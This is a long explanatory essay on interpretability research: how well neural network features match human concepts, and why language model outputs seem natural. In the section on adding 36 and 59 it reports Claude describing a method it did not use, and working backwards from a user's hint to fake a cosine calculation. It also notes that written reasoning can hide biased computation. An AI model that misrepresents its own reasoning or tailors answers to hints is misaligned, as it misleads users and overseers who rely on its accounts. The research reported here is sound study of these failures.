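A circle refutes the claim that every concept has a single direction, but contributions to an activation can still add up. Tuesday's activation can be the sum of 0.62 times one direction, 0.78 times another, and whatever else the sentence contributes. Engels and colleagues accept this and call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a flat space of few dimensions. They propose replacing the sum of directions with a sum of contributions from low-dimensional spaces that overlap only slightly. An ordinary feature is the case where the space has one dimension.

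This revision makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because a space with enough dimensions can hold any shape. The hypothesis would explain little if researchers could add dimensions whenever a concept failed to fit. Requiring features to be irreducible limits this, but Engels and colleagues had to relax their definition to apply it to real activations. They acknowledge that the resulting scores are partly subjective.

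Testing whether contributions add up requires a different experiment. If they do, the step from Monday to Tuesday should be the same in a sentence about school as in one about a football match. Yang and colleagues measure this kind of consistency with an alignment score, which they note rarely reaches 1 in practice.

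## How closely do the features match human concepts?

A network can represent "animal" as a single direction and still separate animals from other things differently than people do. The label "animal" doesn't show this difference, so researchers collect people's judgments about a fixed list of words or objects and compare them with judgments or measurements from a model.

### Which one doesn't belong?

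The largest comparisons use the odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and pick the one least like the other two. A database called THINGS has about 4.7 million of these choices, made by 12,340 people, for 1,854 everyday objects. That is 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible sets of three.

The third object determines which similarities count. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. They belong together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, which has more in common with milk than a tomato does.

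To explain the choices, researchers give each object a list of weights, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their weights. The probability that people pair them is e to the power of that similarity, divided by the total of the same quantity for all three pairs. Here are some invented weights for "food", "drink" and "furniture":

tomato: (2, 0, 0)

milk: (1, 1, 0)

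wine: (0, 3, 0)

table: (0, 0, 2)

Among tomato, milk and table, tomato and milk have a similarity of 2, and the other pairs have 0. The table is therefore the odd one out with probability e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 79%. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 3, tomato and milk still have 2, and tomato and wine have 0. The tomato is then the odd one out with probability e³ / (e³ + e² + 1) = 71%.

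In the real studies, a program finds the dimensions by adjusting the weights until they predict the recorded choices, while keeping most weights at or near zero. People then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights.

Researchers can give a model that answers questions the same test they give people. For other networks, they compare the activation vectors for three pictures, find the most similar pair and count the remaining object as the network's choice of the odd one out.

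Representational similarity analysis is a more general method. It measures the similarity of every pair of objects in one system, does the same for another system, and correlates the two lists of similarities. For 48 objects, each list has 1,128 entries. The two systems need to share only the set of objects, so the method can compare a network with people's ratings or with brain scans.

### Ordering animals by size

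In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022), Grand, Blank and colleagues tested whether word vectors contain people's judgments about particular properties. They made an axis for each property by subtracting the vectors of words with opposite meanings. Kozlowski and Boutyline later did the same with language models. The size axis ran from "small", "little" and "tiny" to "large", "big" and "huge", and an animal's position on it estimated the animal's size. Other axes put the same animals in a different order. Dolphins and alligators, for example, are similar in size but far apart in how dangerous they are.

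The vectors came from GloVe, which, like word2vec, learns from how often words occur together. Grand and colleagues ran 52 tests, each combining one of nine categories with one of 17 properties. In each test, they compared the words' positions on the property's axis with ratings by 25 people. The median correlation was 0.47, and the correlations ranged from −0.15 for the cost of cities to 0.94 for the gender of first names. In the median test, the axis put 65% of pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50% for guessing. The size axis matched people's ratings well for animals and mythological creatures.

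A few obvious cases, such as whales and mice, could have produced these correlations. Grand and colleagues therefore removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 32 tests with significant results. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, but people also agreed less with one another about the items that remained.

Both ends of the axis were necessary. When the researchers used only one end, such as "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation across the 52 tests was 0.06. Subtracting the opposite words presumably removes what "big" and "small" share, such as being common adjectives, and leaves mostly size.

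The researchers chose the ends of each axis, so these results show that size can be read from the vectors, but not that training singled out size as a dimension.

### Dimensions from a model's own choices

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave about 4.7 million odd-one-out questions to each of two models that are now old. GPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. The researchers then fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices, rather than choosing the dimensions in advance. An earlier study had found the same number of dimensions for people.

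It was easy to name 60 of the 66 dimensions for GPT-3.5, 57 for Gemini and 62 for people. All three sets included animals, food, technology and transport. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. Du and colleagues also report that people and both models shared 38 dimensions, but that count uses a correlation threshold of 0.2, at which one dimension accounts for only 4% of the variance in the other.

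People had separate dimensions for white, red and black, which the models lacked. The models had narrower categories, such as vegetables, where people had a broader one for food. People's choices also drew on more dimensions per object. It took 7 to 13 dimensions to predict them almost as well as the full set did, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5's choices and 2 to 10 for Gemini's.

These dimensions summarize a model's answers, so they aren't features in the sense of patterns inside the network. Du and colleagues compared answers with internal vectors in two open models, using 48 objects. For Qwen2-VL, a similarity table built from the model's answers correlated with people's at 0.70, but one built from its image vectors correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which reads only text, the figures were 0.51 for answers and 0.49 for vectors. A model's answers can therefore match human similarity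 judgments more closely than its vectors do. Qwen2-VL's vectors came from the part that processes images, and the part that processes language may have made its answers closer to people's.

### Smell, touch and movement

The missing color dimensions suggest that models match people less well on what things look and feel like. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 4,442 words. They took human ratings from two published surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people, and gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini instructions that matched the surveys'.

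Seven of the rating scales covered properties such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six covered the senses, including how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five covered movement, including how much people experience it through actions with the torso. For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues tested whether the model agreed with individual people significantly less than people agreed with one another. The table counts the comparisons in which the model's agreement was not significantly lower.

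| Scales | Comparisons at the human level |
|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement.

Agreeing with a person as well as another person does is a fairly easy test for a model, because individual ratings are noisy. If two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.49 and their differences are random, the average rating of a large group will have a correlation of 0.7 with each person's ratings. A model with a correlation of 0.5 would pass the test but still miss much of what people agree on. This makes the low counts for the senses and movement more striking.

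Training on images may help a model's concepts match people's. GPT-4's training included images, and its largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on the scales that people's ratings link to vision. The strength of that link explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between scales. For Gemini and PaLM, it explained 26%. But the two models in each pair may also differ in size and training text, so Xu and colleagues present this only as a pilot analysis.

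An earlier study, *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind* (De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues, 2021), added visual or emotional information to word vectors learned from text. In one task, people picked the most closely related pair from three words, such as "rose", "tulip" and "daffodil". The added information improved predictions of people's judgments, especially when the words belonged to the same category, and also helped with abstract words.

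### Robins and penguins

People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Psychologists call this typicality and have measured it since the 1970s. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared three classic sets of ratings, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, with the vectors of more than 40 models.

Researchers sorted each model's vectors into groups with k-means, a method that puts each item in the group whose average vector is closest. They then compared these groups with the human categories, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. The score was about 0.55 at the models' best layers. BERT-large, which has only 340 million weights, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times larger.

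The match with human judgments was much weaker for typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared it with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, but roughly 0.25 to 0.4 for Word2vec, GloVe and BERT. The layers that separated categories best generally matched the ratings less well than the input vectors did.

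Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but lose the finer structure within them. Part of the gap may come from their measure, because the similarity between "robin" and "bird" reflects everything the two words share. Grand and colleagues' method also nearly failed when they used only one end of an axis. An axis from atypical to typical examples might recover more of this finer structure.

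Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a set of groups by adding two quantities, and a lower total is better. One is the information that an item's group gives about which item it is:

log₂(number of items) − average of log₂(size of the item's group)

For eight animals in two groups of four, this is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The other quantity is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the average vector of its group. The groups that k-means found in the models' vectors scored better than the human categories, but this is weak evidence that people organize concepts less efficiently. K-means chooses groups to make those distances small, so categories that people made without seeing the vectors would almost inevitably score worse.

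### An "animal" dimension that includes cages

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used the odd-one-out task to study VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They computed its choices for 20 million sets of three pictures, drawn from 24,102 pictures of the objects in THINGS. These choices yielded 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people. The similarity tables for the network and for people had a correlation of 0.55, and the best-matched pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80.

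Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from the network, judged whether each dimension was mainly visual or mainly about meaning. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, such as being food or technology. More of the network's dimensions were visual, such as "round" or "stringy", or mixed, such as "green and organic". Four other networks also leaned towards visual properties, though CLIP, which learns from images and captions, did so less strongly.

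One of VGG-16's dimensions seemed to represent animals. The usual checks, including heat maps of the relevant parts of each picture and images generated to score as highly as possible, supported the dimensions' labels. But when Mahner and colleagues compared the animal dimension with its human counterpart picture by picture, they found mismatches that they would have missed by looking only at the top-scoring pictures. Some animals scored very low on the network's version, and cages and mesh scored high.

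VGG-16 and people also often chose the same odd one out for different reasons. For example, a person might pair a lion with a house cat because both are cats, while a network might pair them because their fur is similar in color and texture. Agreement on the odd one out is therefore only indirect evidence of a shared concept.

### Comparisons with brain scans

Du and colleagues also compared their dimensions with brain activity, recorded with functional MRI while people looked at photographs of natural scenes. They used the dimensions to predict which scenes would produce similar patterns of activity. Gemini's dimensions did about 85% as well as those derived from people's choices, and GPT-3.5's did about 60% as well. When they predicted the activity at each point in the brain separately, GPT-3.5's dimensions did 90% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's nearly matched them. The gap between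 models and people therefore depends a good deal on the method. These percentages are relative to the human dimensions, which don't predict brain activity perfectly either.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, found much weaker agreement in a network that learned only to judge whether a picture belongs to a given category. During training, the network learns 20 numbers to represent each category. The researchers compared these numbers with brain scans of 26 people naming pictures of 95 objects. After they removed what ordinary image features could explain, the average correlation with the part of the visual cortex they studied was very small, at 0.04, though clearly above zero across 30 trained copies of the network.

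The average of the 30 copies matched human concepts better than the individual copies did. Its correlation was 0.29 with a set of dimensions derived from odd-one-out choices and 0.14 with a set of properties chosen based on brain research. Individual copies averaged below 0.1 on both, so much of each copy's structure was specific to that copy.

Functional MRI also pools the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so unlike the electrode recordings that revealed concept cells, it can't show whether the brain has a unit for a particular concept.

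### Does the match come from human language?

Language models may match human concepts because they learn from text in which people have already sorted things into categories such as cats, capitals and funerals. Grand and colleagues' results show how much of human judgment can be recovered from word counts alone. Xu and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, because people seldom write about using their torso to experience a flower.

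Many image networks learn from categories that people chose. Du and colleagues found that SimCLR, an image model trained without labels, had hardly any dimensions for meaning. This suggests that labels or captions account for much of the match between features and human concepts, but not all of it, since Le and colleagues' network developed a weak cat detector from unlabeled video. Even that video reflected human choices, because people decided what to film and many evidently filmed cats.

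### Or from the structure of the world?

Another explanation is that the world has structure that any good learner would find. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed one version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. To predict what a cat will do next, an observer needs to know that it is a cat and where it is, but not the position of every hair. If most detail is useless for most predictions, very different learners should arrive at similar summaries.

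*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distance between examples in increasingly similar ways. It proposes that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes this proposed model as one whose dot products would equal the pointwise mutual information of events in the world. Word2vec's dot products approximate the same quantity for words in a text.

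One way to measure convergence is to count shared neighbors. Suppose we have 1,000 photographs with captions. For a photograph of a cat, we take the ten nearest photographs in a vision model, and for its caption, the ten nearest captions in a language model. If four of those captions belong to photographs among the ten, the overlap is 0.4. By chance, it would be about 0.01.

Work published in 2026 has weakened the case for convergence. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the finding that better models are more alike holds only for this neighbor measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) interprets that work as suggesting that some of the apparent agreement comes from a growing number of chance correlations. For example,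 two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 80 layers each have 6,400. If researchers report the best match, larger models will tend to score higher even when their representations are unrelated. Shuffling the captions and repeating the search would show how high a score chance alone can produce.

There are also conceptual objections. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that models share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that a probability distribution over events in the world is not a representation, so representations can't converge on it. They could converge on accurate knowledge of the distribution, but the paper criticizes Huh and colleagues for not discussing this. *The Concept of Representation in ML* objects that similarity scores can't determine what a representation is about. Two models could agree perfectly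 whether both respond only to cats or both also respond to realistic toy cats.

If the world's structure shapes both models and people, better models should match people more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests this prediction with brain recordings. The behavioral evidence is mixed. GPT-4 matched people's ratings better than GPT-3.5 did, but Shani and colleagues found that BERT-large and even word2vec rivaled much larger models at forming human categories.

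Guo and colleagues tested more directly whether words and pictures share structure. They trained their network to recognize 99 categories of picture, using word2vec vectors in place of the network's own 20 numbers, and then gave it the word vector for a hundredth. It classified pictures as belonging to that category or not with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the relations between words carried over to pictures to some extent. But its image features came from a pretrained network that may have already learned to recognize the new category. And since people produced both the text and the picture categories, the result can't separate the structure of the world from the structure of human language. A cleaner test would use a network that learns without labels or text, from footage that nobody framed, such as recordings from a camera on a moving robot.

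### Or from what researchers can name?

Researchers may also overestimate the match because they notice the features they can name and pass over the rest. Heap and colleagues gave clear labels to features of random language models, which shows how easily this could happen. But Du and colleagues found no interpretable dimensions when they applied their method to random representations, so their 66 dimensions are probably not just a product of generous labeling. VGG-16's animal dimension tracks animals to some extent, but its name makes the match look closer than it is.

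A fixed list of items limits this kind of selection, since researchers can't drop the items on which a model and people disagree. But every object in THINGS and every item in the typicality ratings has a name, so these tests could easily miss a feature for something people have no word for.

Some researchers now train models to match people, which makes the models' agreement with people harder to interpret. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses dimensions from human behavior, and *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) uses brain signals. If such a model chooses the same odd one out as people, that may show only that the extra training worked.

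## Why do the outputs seem intuitive, and when does that mislead?

When people call a language model's output intuitive, they may mean that it fits what they would expect a person to write, or that the model reached it by quick association rather than explicit steps, much as people recognize a face.

A reader can judge whether an answer fits, but not how the model reached it. An answer that appears at once, with no written reasoning, can still depend on intermediate steps and not only on association. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, went from Dallas to Texas to Austin within a single pass through its layers, which is how a model computes each token.

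### A note that never mentions death

Suppose someone asks a model to write to a neighbor, Ruth, who "lost her husband, Tom, on Sunday". The model writes: "I was so sorry to hear about Tom. He always had time to stop and talk, and we'll all miss him. I'm bringing dinner on Thursday, and there's no need to write back."

Most readers would find this apt, though neither the request nor the note contains "death" or "died". A feature for death would not be enough to produce it:

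| Part of the note | What the model has to represent | What might happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| "so sorry to hear about Tom" | "Lost her husband" means that he died | It offers to help look for him |
| "He always had time" | Tom died, and Ruth is the reader | It writes about Ruth in the past tense |
| "we'll all miss him" | Grief, and how people express it | It wishes her a great week |
| "bringing dinner" | What neighbors do for someone in mourning | It recommends a lawyer |
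| No word for death | People often avoid the word in such notes | It asks how he died |

A death feature would probably make the word "death" more likely, so other features would have to favor the gentler wording in the last row.

This example is invented, and the middle column is a guess about what a model would need. It might need less, because condolence notes are formulaic and a feature for the genre could supply most of the wording. Researchers could test this by changing the request to say that Ruth lost her husband at the airport. They could also ablate the death feature on the original request. If the model still wrote the same note, the note did not depend on that feature.

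### From features to natural writing

The argument that features make outputs seem natural has four steps:

1. The model groups inputs roughly as people do.
2. Later layers respond to the group rather than to particular words, so what the model learns about one member carries over to the others.
3. The model therefore generalizes, draws analogies and chooses associations much as people do.
4. People find an output natural when it matches what they would have expected.

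In the second step, a feature with strength α and direction d could add α(d · u) to the score of a possible next token, where u is that token's vector and any later layers are ignored. Suppose "died" and "lost her husband" both activate "death" at a strength of 3, and d · u is 0.5 for "sorry". Each phrase then adds 1.5 to the score of "sorry", even if "sorry" rarely followed "lost her husband" in the training data.

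The first step has the most evidence. Researchers have measured how well models match people's judgments about words and objects, and the match is better for broad categories than for details such as which birds are typical. Interventions support the second step in particular cases. For example, the same features for "opposite" worked in English, French and Chinese. Narrow tests, such as ordering animals by size, support the third step, but it is an inference for open-ended writing like Ruth's note.

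The fourth step is also an inference. The best-known studies of features don't link them directly to how natural people find a model's writing. Du and colleagues compared models with people on odd-one-out choices, and Wu and colleagues had another language model rate the fluency of steered answers. A direct test would ablate the features that Ruth's note seems to depend on and ask people to rate the results. They would also rate notes written with random features ablated, without knowing which were which.

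Natural output also has a simpler explanation. Models are trained to predict what people wrote, so their text should resemble human writing however they work inside. Beckmann and Queloz discuss an extreme case, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up each reply in an enormous table. Its replies could seem natural even though it has no learned features.

Features are more useful as an explanation when the input is new, because a lookup table has no entry for it. Real models appear to use both memorized text and reusable structure. Beckmann and Queloz cite an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model then recited less of its training text and answered fewer questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a supplied text.

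### Adding 36 and 59

Even a correct answer with a sensible explanation can come from an unfamiliar process. Lindsey and colleagues traced the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59, and found two main paths running in parallel:

- An approximate path combined features for "near 36" and "near 60" and activated a feature for sums near 92.
- An exact path combined features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 and activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

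Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. But the features behind its answer were the same parallel ones as before.

Claude's explanation of how it added the numbers describes a correct method, but not the one it used. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), this may be because Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do the arithmetic without such help.

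The process partly resembles a person's, since people also memorize that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But Claude also uses this knowledge where few people would notice a sum. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

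Other models also use unfamiliar methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. They proposed that the models add by rotating positions on the helix, somewhat like the hands of a clock. The Llama model that Feucht and colleagues studied also uses circles to add.

Claude's explanations can also hide where an answer came from. In another test, a user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had already got 4. The researchers found that Claude worked backwards from this hint. It divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine, in written steps that looked like an ordinary calculation. The cosine is actually about 0.76.

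### Details that sound right

Ruth's note has a similar problem. The model made up the detail that Tom "always had time to stop and talk", which had no basis in the request. A stranger would find it touching, but Ruth wouldn't if she remembers Tom as a shy man who avoided the neighbors.

Lindsey and colleagues found one mechanism behind invented facts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a circuit that causes refusals to answer is on by default, and features for familiar names switch it off. Anthropic reports that when researchers activated the "known answer" features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model's output stated that he played chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model has learned a name but nothing else about the person.

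A condolence note doesn't normally trigger this kind of refusal, so the invented detail about Tom may have another cause. But in both cases, the model can produce a plausible detail without having the fact.

### Defining a concept without being able to use it

A person's explanation is a useful shortcut for judging what else they can do. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) points out that we can assess someone quickly by asking for the principle behind something or posing a hard new case, even if we know nothing about their past performance. The shortcut works only if people who can explain a principle can also use it.

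*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that can explain a concept can also use it. The name refers to villages that were supposedly only facades. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to produce words that rhymed. When asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't.

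The study starts from the idea that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. A few well-chosen questions can therefore reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a "keystone" if only a person with the right concept could answer all of them correctly. A keystone is a valid test for models only if the models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

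They used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and tested seven models. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to use the concept in three ways:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27% |
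| Write an example under given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two numbers in the top row differ because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task so that guessing would score 1. A score of 0.55 therefore means the models were right nearly three-quarters of the time.

The researchers also had models produce an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asked in a separate prompt whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o disagreed with its earlier answer in about 32% of cases. o3-mini, a model trained to reason in writing before answering, did so in under 2%. But consistency didn't guarantee correct use. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was almost as consistent and still got 39% of the writing tasks wrong.

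These results show that a good definition was weak evidence that these models could use a concept. They are less convincing as evidence that no person would fail in the same way, because Mancoridis and colleagues support that claim with examples of mistakes, not scores from people on the same tasks. Some tasks asked whether a Reddit post showed a psychological bias, which many people who can define the bias might find difficult to judge. The models are also old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

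A model that fails to use knowledge may still have the concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "reversal curse", in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent. If both facts are in the prompt, models reverse them easily. So the problem seems to be how training stores the fact, rather than a failure to understand that the relation can be read both ways.

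Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of an argument, but that other mechanisms, which respond to the argument's content, can override it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises sound absurd. People make the same kind of mistake, so this error might seem intuitive.

### When a natural association is a prejudice

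If a model learns associations from people, it should learn their prejudices too. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed this for word vectors in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words. For word vectors, they replaced reaction times with cosine similarity:

association of w = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

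A word's association is its average similarity to pleasant words minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. If those averages are 0.4 and 0.1, the association is 0.3. Flowers had more pleasant associations than insects, as they do for most people. By the same measure, names common among white Americans had more pleasant associations than names common among Black Americans.

The researchers also measured how strongly the vectors for occupations were associated with words for women. This association had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs. The vectors therefore reflected both a fact about employment and a prejudice about names, and the statistics of nearby words don't distinguish the two.

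Newer models often avoid openly prejudiced statements but still make biased associations. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues asked eight models to pair words and to choose between people, and found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The tests used only the models' answers, so they don't show which features are responsible.

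A model's written reasoning may not reveal these associations. In the Persuasion interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau points out that developers train models not to write offensive or biased text. This training can make the written reasoning look unbiased even if the underlying computation is biased.

If the model tended to write notes offering widowers a home-cooked meal and widows help with the gutters, each note would read naturally to someone who assumed that men need help with cooking and women with repairs. To detect the pattern, one would have to swap the names Ruth and Tom in many requests and compare the offers.

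### Do these features amount to understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding, each tied to something researchers can look for inside a model. They argue that it is too crude to ask simply whether models understand.

In conceptual understanding, a single feature links different descriptions of the same thing. The main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

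Understanding the state of the world involves linking features into facts and keeping track of changes. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They could still read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they changed a piece in this internal board, the model produced moves that were legal only in the changed position.

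Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a scale that returns to 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. The model first memorized its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles and add the rotations, which makes the sums wrap around automatically.

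Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" in models, where such mechanisms operate alongside memorized answers and crude shortcuts. Readers can't tell from good output which of these produced it.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller made a well-known case against the idea that language models understand language. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus listens in, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and then takes one person's place. It manages small talk well, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to use some sticks for defense, the octopus can't help because it has never learned what the words refer to.

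On this view, meaning connects words to what people want to communicate about the world, and text contains only the words. The octopus might learn to write Ruth's note, and might even develop a feature that links funerals, grief and casseroles, without any idea what it is for someone to die.

The argument's prediction about performance has held up poorly, since current models can give sensible advice about many unfamiliar practical problems. Many models also learn from images. But a critic can accept both points and still hold that the right internal patterns aren't enough for meaning.

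Beckmann and Queloz consider the related objection that someone could work out where the jet streams are from a climate model's variables, but we wouldn't say the model understands jet streams. They reply that Othello-GPT's representation of the board is easier to read than the jet streams are, seems to mirror the layout of a real board, and affects the model's moves. This is a good answer to the charge that researchers have decoded something the model doesn't use, but it doesn't answer Bender and Koller, because the representation still connects only to lists of moves.

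Other critics, including Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet, have argued that language models combine stored heuristics or templates instead of working out new rules. Beckmann and Queloz accept part of this criticism. They point to the models' difficulties with ARC-AGI, a test made up of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. That evidence is out of date for the first version of the test. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. However, the scores don't show how the model finds the rules.

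In a later paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) propose judging a model's understanding by the process that produces its output. By their standard, a model understands a subject to the extent that it has internal mechanisms that match how the subject works, and these mechanisms operate when needed and control the output. Their example is a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case and has to decide how far to trust its diagnosis.

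Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it answered a medical question. The prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and Claude had to choose one other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt never named the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. This is much better evidence of medical reasoning than a plausible answer alone, but it comes from one textbook case.

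The standard is hard to apply because a model may have several ways to do the same task. Queloz and Beckmann cite work by Chen and colleagues, who searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could perform a task by itself. They found several circuits with little overlap. Finding one good mechanism therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use it for its next answer.

Queloz and Beckmann also argue that critics can't avoid the idea of understanding by talking only about pattern matching. The doctor still has to distinguish patterns that follow the causes of a disease from patterns that follow medical phrasing, and that distinction is much of what people normally use the word "understanding" to express. This is a strong argument for keeping the distinction, but a critic could accept it and still reserve the word for beings whose words connect to the world in the way Bender and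 Koller require.
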